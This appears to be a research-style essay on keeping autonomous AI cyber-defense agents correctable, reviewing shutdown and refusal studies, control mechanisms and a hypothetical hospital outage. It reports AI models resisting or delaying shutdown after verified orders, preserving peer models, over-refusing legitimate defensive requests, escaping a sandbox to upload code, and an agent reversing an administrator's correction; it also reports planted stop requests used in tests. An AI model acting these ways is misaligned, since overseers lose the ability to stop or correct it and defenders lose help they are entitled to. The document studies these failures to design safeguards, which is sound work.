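Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, consider the earlier shutdown tests confounded by ambiguous wording. They built seven office-like tasks, such as submitting an analysis before the computer it runs on goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions usually forbade. The shortcuts involved avoiding shutdown, taking extra resources or bypassing a rule. They varied one condition at a time, including whether anyone was monitoring and how much was at stake.

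Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and 85% of the cases occurred in three of the seven tasks. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more runs out of 210.

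That last finding is relevant to a defender cut off from its operators. If its official procedure is to ask for approval and nobody can answer, its situation is much like that of the models whose official route was blocked. However, the study did not test such an agent, and many of the shortcuts the models took had nothing to do with resisting correction.

The newest large study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), directly addresses the problem behind tamper protection, that an order to stop may be forged. It inserts a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and records how a model responds. In the main tests, the model could ask a separate controller to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. The study ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models.

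On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on another, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The gap between the two problem sets was wider for Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, which failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on the first and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. This is a reason to be less optimistic than Thorstad about unfamiliar situations, since a model that stops reliably on one kind of programming task may not do so on another.

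Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some, they hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent would read while working. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone who can write to the file or database could have put it there. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
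|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check a request's source, models tended either to fail to comply with genuine requests or to obey planted ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted request but failed to comply with nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the planted ones.

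Which error costs more overall depends on how common forgeries are. In the tamper protection example, obeying a forged order costs $10 million and refusing a genuine one costs $1 million. If 20% of orders are forged, Fable 5's error rates would cost about $247,000 per order and Gemini's about $1.66 million, which is more than refusing every order would cost. If only 1% are forged, Gemini's would cost less, at about $121,000 per order against $231,000 for Fable 5's. These figures are rough, since each model received only 32 planted requests, but they show why no fixed level of suspicion suits every network.

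The signature check greatly reduced non-compliance for most models, so much of what looked like resistance was probably doubt about the request. In the sessions with real developers, however, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature. These responses made up slightly less than 1% of all responses in those sessions. The models often gave unfinished work as a reason. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then put off stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Non-compliance after confirmation is the closest these experiments come to a corrigibility failure in the strict sense, because the agent knew that a legitimate operator had told it to stop.

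The study's limits mean it may overstate or understate how readily models resist being stopped. It did not test whether an agent would try to prevent an operator from sending the request to stop, and it used only goals supplied in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. The researchers also blocked the commands that models proposed, so a reply agreeing to stop does not prove that a running agent would have stayed stopped. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the programming benchmarks as evaluations but rated the developer sessions about as test-like as real use.

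Models may also resist for reasons other than an unfinished task. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew others were present. The researchers suggested the models might be reproducing human patterns of loyalty, or that they had "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". This would matter if operators asked one defensive agent to help remove another. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that such tests put models under specialized pressure, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

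### When models refuse defenders

A defender can also fail its operators by refusing their requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate defensive purpose, but three models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful.

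The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. Defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them, so their requests resemble an attacker's.

Models refused more often when a request said the work was authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned, for instance, being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate for the authorized group fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could have come from asking again, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authority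 with people trying to trick them.

The most striking result is that the models refused 50% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorization. It is also the least reliable result, because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests were of this kind. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

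A model that refuses to analyze malware may still stop at once when told to, so declining a task is different from resisting shutdown. The two overlap in requests to change settings. Hardening a system consists largely of such changes, and an operator might need a defensive agent to change its own settings. An agent that treats the operator's stated authority as a warning sign could refuse. Campbell and colleagues add that an agent working alone cannot rephrase a refused request as a student can, and might report the job as finished when it was not. Their data came from single exchanges, so this remains a prediction.

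The study and the results of Biyani and colleagues together suggest that a written claim of authority to a language model is poor evidence that the sender has that authority, just as a command from a local administrator account is poor evidence for Defender. In both settings, checking a signature works better than judging the words.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

In its risk reports, Anthropic tries to judge a model as a whole, which tests of particular behaviors do not do, even taken together. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and one way such a model could do harm is by resisting correction.

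METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also described METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

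The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, with far more access, METR examined a different section, on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

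A judgment based on a system's limited ability must be revisited whenever that ability grows. Older security software did not raise this problem, since a new version of Falcon was no better than the last at planning a way around its administrators. An autonomous defender does, because it must find weaknesses in a network, act across many machines and anticipate an opponent's next move, and it would need the same skills to resist correction. METR's main reason, limited ability, therefore gives buyers of a highly capable defender little reassurance.

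### Which parts of the precedent carry over

The accidental failures apply most directly to AI. An AI agent runs on the same kinds of computers as antivirus software and depends on the same kinds of networks for its instructions. Whatever its aims, an agent that isolates the wrong server or deletes the wrong file can lose the channel its operators use to correct it, as McAfee's product did. Copies of one model may also share a fault, as computers with the same detection rules did, so many agents could fail together.

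The pressure on designers also applies to AI, because it comes from attackers and not from the type of software. The difficulty of telling a genuine order from a forged one applies as well, and the tests by Biyani and colleagues reproduced it in language models. Engineers can use the history of security software for these problems without first settling whether AI systems have aims.

The reassuring side of the precedent transfers less well to AI. In 2010 and 2024, technicians could write down a few steps and expect them to work on every affected machine. We would need new evidence to expect the same with an agent that plans and learns. Ideally, that evidence would come from repeated attempts to stop the same agent after it has had a chance to adapt.

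Resistance that nobody specified also needs separate evidence, because neither Sony BMG's cloak nor CrowdStrike's crash is evidence about it. Experiments so far have found it at low rates in most recent models, usually when work was unfinished, and mostly in programming or office tasks with low stakes. A more relevant test would put an agent in charge of a simulated network during an attack, with an intruder forging some orders and a real operator sending others. The test would measure how often the agent obeyed a verified order to stop while the attack continued.

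## How can an autonomous cyber-defense agent be kept correctable?

Nobody can yet be sure that an AI agent will accept correction during an attack, so the people who deploy one need safeguards that work even when the agent is wrong about who is correcting it. A hypothetical incident at a hospital illustrates what each safeguard would change and how it could fail.

### An incident at a hospital

Suppose a hospital has an agent that can isolate computers and disable accounts without approval. At 2:00 a.m. the IT department begins moving staff accounts to a new login server, the machine that checks everyone's passwords. Nobody has told the agent. The old server starts sending out thousands of account records, as it might if an intruder were stealing them, so at 2:10 the agent isolates it.

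Nurses who have already signed in can keep working until their sessions expire, but everyone else loses access to patient records and the electronic drug cabinets. At 2:20 the on-call administrator uses an emergency account to reconnect the server. The agent detects a rarely used account reversing its action in the middle of the night and concludes that the intruder has stolen an administrator's password. At 2:21 it isolates the server again and disables the account.

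The administrator has other accounts but can't use them to open the agent's console, because the console checks passwords with the isolated server. At 5:10 a network engineer reaches the hospital, switches off the agent by hand and reconnects the server.

The hospital lost ten minutes to the false alarm and almost three hours to the agent's response to the correction. Parts of this have already happened with simpler software, such as when Microsoft Defender locked everyone out of Marcio Enriquez's test network.

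### Limits on what the agent may touch

The hospital could block the agent from acting on the login server, the agent's own updater, and the mechanism for stopping it. McAfee's product in 2010 and Sophos's in 2012 had no such limits, and both damaged files needed for their own repair. With these limits, the hospital's agent would have raised an alarm at 2:10 and left the login server running.

A complete exemption, though, would make a real intruder safest on one of the network's most valuable machines. A narrower rule could let the agent block a single account or connection on the login server but not cut off the whole machine.

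A list of protected machines can fail to prevent indirect harm. An agent forbidden to isolate the login server might isolate the network switch that connects it, or every computer on the wards, and staff would still be locked out. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on the total effect, such as no more than 20 computers isolated at once without approval. Fast-moving ransomware could infect more than 20 before anyone answered a request for approval, so the limit would have to depend on how quickly staff can respond.

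Another approach is to divide the work among several agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each agent one stage of defense or a narrow part of one. Each agent then has fewer possible actions, which makes it easier to train. At the hospital, an agent that could only isolate computers could not have disabled the administrator's account.

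But narrow agents can do harm together. One might isolate the server, a second might disable the administrator's account, and a third might treat both actions as confirmation of an attack. Lazer and colleagues list such cascading failures among the risks of multi-agent systems.

Something other than the agent's instructions has to enforce these limits. OpenAI reports that one of its models spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block its outside access, then used it to upload work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up. A hospital can strengthen its limits by never giving the agent credentials for the protected systems, though an agent that is good at finding weaknesses may still get around this.

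### Separating judgment from enforcement

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) puts an ordinary program between a language model and the network it defends. The model can investigate and request actions, but only the program can carry them out. The program treats the model's output as untrusted, even when it sounds sensible.

Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request and the information it must supply with each one. A prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file describes the network, including which services are normal there. When an alarm goes off, the model can search the network's records a limited number of times. It must finish with a report in a fixed format, which Barbieri and colleagues call a typed report because each field must hold a particular type of data.

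The program first checks that the report is complete and correctly formatted, then that the requested action is in the manifest. If either check fails, the program takes no action and records the reason. The design includes a third check, that the target appears in the records the model saw, but the prototype could run it only after a trial ended.

Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a simulated company network during an attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware. One looked for an intruder's control traffic and the other for stolen data leaving the network. Each agent could request only a network block. The table gives the results of the 18 trials, six for each model.

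| Model | Attack blocked | No valid final report | Valid report, attack not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the attack got no further than the first computer and no files were stolen. In the other five, it reached seven computers and took four files. Four of those five trials failed because of formatting errors. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its last message, so the program did not act. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but it could also have meant acting on a conclusion the model had since abandoned. A strict program makes the agent easier to control, but it also gives an attacker a reason to confuse the agent, since a garbled report leaves the network undefended.

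At the hospital, this design would not have prevented the first mistake if the manifest allowed the agent to isolate servers. The report would have been correctly formatted, the action permitted, and the login server present in the records. All three checks test whether the agent may make a request, not whether its diagnosis is right. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted action can still be wrong if it affects a shared service. They ran no trials without an attack, so their results don't show how often the agents would block something harmless.

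The context file might have helped more. In one trial, one outside address received both harmless monitoring data and the intruder's traffic. GPT-5.2 told the two apart by program and port number and blocked only the malicious connection. If the hospital's IT staff had entered the planned move in the context file, the agent might have recognized it. But staff can forget to do this, and an intruder who could edit the file could make an attack look like scheduled work.

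The separate program could also protect the administrator's correction by rejecting any request to isolate a machine within an hour after a verified operator reconnects it. The agent could still have classified the administrator as an intruder, but it could not have isolated the machine again during that hour, and the outage would have ended at 2:20. The program would need to authenticate the operator's order reliably, because an intruder with a stolen account could otherwise get the same protection. It would also have to prevent the agent from disabling the operator's account in the meantime.

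PocketAgents has no such rule yet. It also has no time-limited blocks and no way to require several people's approval before an agent affects shared systems, two gaps that Barbieri and colleagues point out. Their design assumes that an attacker cannot change the manifests or the program that checks reports. Anyone who could change them would control what every agent is allowed to do, so the hospital would have to guard those files as carefully as its administrators' accounts.

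### Isolation that expires

An isolation can also end automatically unless someone renews it, as it does in the preview version of Defender's feature. With a 30-minute limit, the hospital's second isolation would have ended at 2:51, and the login server would have been unavailable for about 40 minutes in total instead of three hours.

A time limit on isolation works only if the agent can't renew the isolation by itself. If it can, let r be the chance that it wrongly renews each time the limit runs out. The isolation then lasts an average of 1/(1 − r) periods. With a 30-minute limit, that is 33 minutes if r is 10%, an hour if r is 50%, and five hours if r is 90%. The hospital's agent would probably be near the top of that range, because whatever made it suspect the server at 2:21 would usually still be there at 2:51.

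Renewing an isolation should therefore depend on a person, or at least on a separate system that uses different evidence. The time limit matters most when nobody can get to the console. Suppose staff lift 95% of false isolations after 20 minutes but cannot get to the console for ten hours in the other 5%. The average false isolation lasts 49 minutes. A one-hour limit reduces that average to 22 minutes, although it shortens only one false isolation in 20.

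In those same cases, the limit would also release a real intruder without review, so an attacker has a reason to keep staff away from the console until the time runs out. The hospital could reduce this risk by restoring the server in stages. When the limit expired, the server could resume checking passwords for the hospital's own computers while its other connections stayed closed. Some intruders could still do harm through password checks alone, but the wards could work.

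The timer that ends a server's isolation has to run in the program that enforces the isolation. If it ran inside the agent, a crash before the timer expired could leave the server cut off indefinitely.

### Human approval for irreversible acts

Some actions are permanent, such as erasing a disk or overwriting another agent, which Blue-17 did to its peer in the NATO scenario. A common proposal would let an agent take reversible actions alone but require a person's approval for permanent ones.

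That rule would not have helped at the hospital, because isolating a server and disabling an account are both reversible. A patient who gets the wrong drug because a nurse could not open a record may not recover, even if the server is restored. The hospital would have to classify actions by their likely consequences on the wards. It might require approval for anything that locks out more than one department, even if an administrator could undo it in seconds.

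With such a rule, the agent would have called the on-call administrator at 2:10. The administrator, who knew about the move, would have refused. This is the only safeguard discussed so far that would have corrected the diagnosis, because it would have given the decision to someone with information the agent lacked.

If nobody answers the agent's call, it needs a default, and either choice can do harm. If it waits, a real intruder gains time, and if it acts, the approval rule means little. A compromise would be a ten-minute isolation while the agent tries a second and third person. The calls must also use a phone system that keeps working when the login server is down.

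Approval becomes less useful as the agent asks for it more often. At three minutes per request, 40 requests a night would take the administrator two hours, and the fortieth would probably get less thought than the first. An intruder benefits if the administrator is tired or busy with false alarms. These are reasons to reserve approval for a few serious actions and use automatic limits for the rest.

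Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can also miss the harm those actions do together. OpenAI makes this point about models that work alone for hours or days, and says the whole sequence of their actions needs monitoring. The hospital's limit of 20 isolated computers would catch some of this harm because it applies to the combined effect of many small actions.

The hospital should apply a different rule to corrections. A verified operator needs to be able to reconnect a machine without the agent's agreement, and the agent should need a person's approval to reverse that decision. In the incident, the agent disagreed with the administrator's correction and reversed it without anyone's approval.

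### A stop mechanism outside the agent

All these safeguards leave the agent running. To stop it reliably, the hospital needs a mechanism that works even if the agent does not obey. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards for its most advanced models, from training to release. They include a central system that can stop the models OpenAI uses in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

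凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in each job. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or send the job's ID to Control Room. A job has to request each new piece of output from the software that runs the model, and that software first checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the request fails. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because recent permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

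The model never receives a request to stop, so it cannot misinterpret one or delay acting on it, as some models did in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. That would also have helped at the hospital, where the agent mistook a correction for part of an attack.

Thirty-five seconds can be long enough for a defense agent to act. In the PocketAgents trials, the first block came between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, so an agent that had already begun work might complete another action after the order to stop. The hospital could prevent this by also sending the order to the program that enforces the agent's decisions, which would then reject any decisions still waiting to be enforced.

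Stopping the agent also does not undo its actions. If the administrator had stopped it at 2:22, the login server would have stayed isolated. The enforcement program therefore has to keep its own list of recent actions and be able to reverse them while the agent is off. Administrators need a way to reach the stop and undo controls without the login server, such as a key in a safe and a separate network connection, just as they need out-of-band recovery for other failed systems.

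OpenAI designed Control Room to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, all requests from the jobs it covers fail until it is working again. That is sensible for research, where a pause mostly just delays work. But if an agent defending a hospital used the same design, an attacker could disable the agent by disabling its stop mechanism. Letting the agent keep running when the mechanism fails would remove the attacker's incentive to disable it, but nobody could then stop the agent if it were faulty.

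A hospital could choose something in between. If the agent lost contact with the stop mechanism, the enforcement program would let it only raise alerts and request short blocks. Ordinary antivirus software would keep running. An intruder could still weaken the defense by cutting that contact, but could not switch it off completely.

OpenAI can also stop its own research models more easily than a hospital can stop a product it has bought, because OpenAI runs the computers that produce the output. If the hospital's agent relies on a model in the vendor's data center, the vendor can stop it, but the hospital must cut the connection or ask the vendor. If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, the hospital can control it directly but has to maintain the stop mechanism itself.

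### Who should hold the override

The hospital should control the agent's stop mechanism, because it owns the network and is responsible for the patients. Several people there should be able to stop the agent. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, having three people instead of one reduces the chance that nobody is available to stop the agent from 10% to 0.1%. But if each person's credentials have a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, having three people also raises the chance of at least one theft to about 3%. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so the hospital could require two people to approve it.

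The vendor's authority over the agent is harder to define. The vendor can discover a fault affecting hundreds of customers before any of them understands it, as CrowdStrike did in 2024. It also controls the updates, which may give it more practical power over the agent than the hospital has.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the country and from updating existing copies after September 29. The department argued that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to misuse its access to customers' computers. Kaspersky denied being a threat and said the decision was based on politics and theoretical concerns rather than an examination of its products. It later withdrew from the United States.

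That September, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' Windows PCs and installed UltraAV, an antivirus program from another company, Pango. Kaspersky said it had told customers by email and wanted to avoid leaving them unprotected. That risk was real, since many people would not have noticed that their antivirus had stopped updating. But some customers said they had received no warning, and a few thought UltraAV was malware.

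The replacement shows that the vendor could swap out a program with full control of a computer without letting the owner choose the new one, though it is not evidence that Russia ever used Kaspersky's access. A hospital should not have to discover after the fact that a different company's agent is defending its network. It could prevent this by requiring its own signature on any new version or replacement, but it would then be responsible for approving urgent fixes in time.

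A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised the same question about an AI vendor. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused in February 2026. In March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

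On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department had cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and its guardrails, and concern that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It held that the law covers a vendor that could deny the government use of its product, whatever the vendor's motives.

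Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling could let the government pressure other suppliers.

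On the other side, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. He was criticizing a California court's August ruling for Anthropic, which set aside a separate designation under a different law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company.

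The appeals court's ruling still stood in late November 2026, but it may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever happens in court, the majority identified a real dependence. A customer that needs new versions of a model also depends on the vendor's decisions about how those versions behave. But almost every company that updates security software has similar influence, so disqualifying vendors for that alone would leave few suppliers. Refusing all updates would be no better, because it would leave the customer with known faults and rules that miss new attacks.

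Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions matters for planning. If the hospital knows in advance what an agent will refuse to do, it can buy a different product or assign that work to people. It cannot plan around a restriction that first appears in an update during an attack. But even a documented refusal can still do harm in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

The case also shows that a customer may need a long time to replace an AI system, even with full authority to do so. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the department called Claude a risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The department could reasonably have wanted both, because abruptly removing a system that people use every day can be dangerous. A hospital with no alternative to its agent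 would face the same problem, so it should find out before an emergency whether it can operate safely without the agent.

The hospital could let the vendor stop a faulty version of the agent after a delay of a few minutes, unless someone at the hospital objected. The hospital's own stop command would work immediately. If an intruder broke into the vendor and tried to stop the agents of many hospitals at once, each hospital would have a chance to keep its own agent running. The vendor should not be able to restart the agent or install another one without the hospital's consent.

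### What government guidance leaves out

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in critical systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise organizations to keep people responsible for safety decisions, build in failsafes, and plan for the AI system's failure.

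These principles would help a hospital, but they leave the hardest choices to the organization. The guidance does not set a maximum time for a stop order to take effect or specify whether the vendor or the owner decides when they disagree. It is also written for physical equipment, whereas a login server is ordinary office technology, even though a hospital cannot treat patients normally without it.

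CISA's advice after the Stryker attack does cover office systems, and a hospital could apply CISA's rule about a second administrator's approval to its defense agent. But the advice is about intruders who misuse a management console, and neither document covers a defense agent that mistakes its own administrator for an intruder.

Regulators could fill part of this gap by requiring a drill. The hospital would isolate a test copy of its login server, have the agent treat every attempt to reconnect it as hostile, and ask the night staff to restore service. The staff would record how long the agent kept acting after the order to stop and how long logins took to restore. They would then repeat the drill with the vendor unreachable and the usual administrator accounts disabled.
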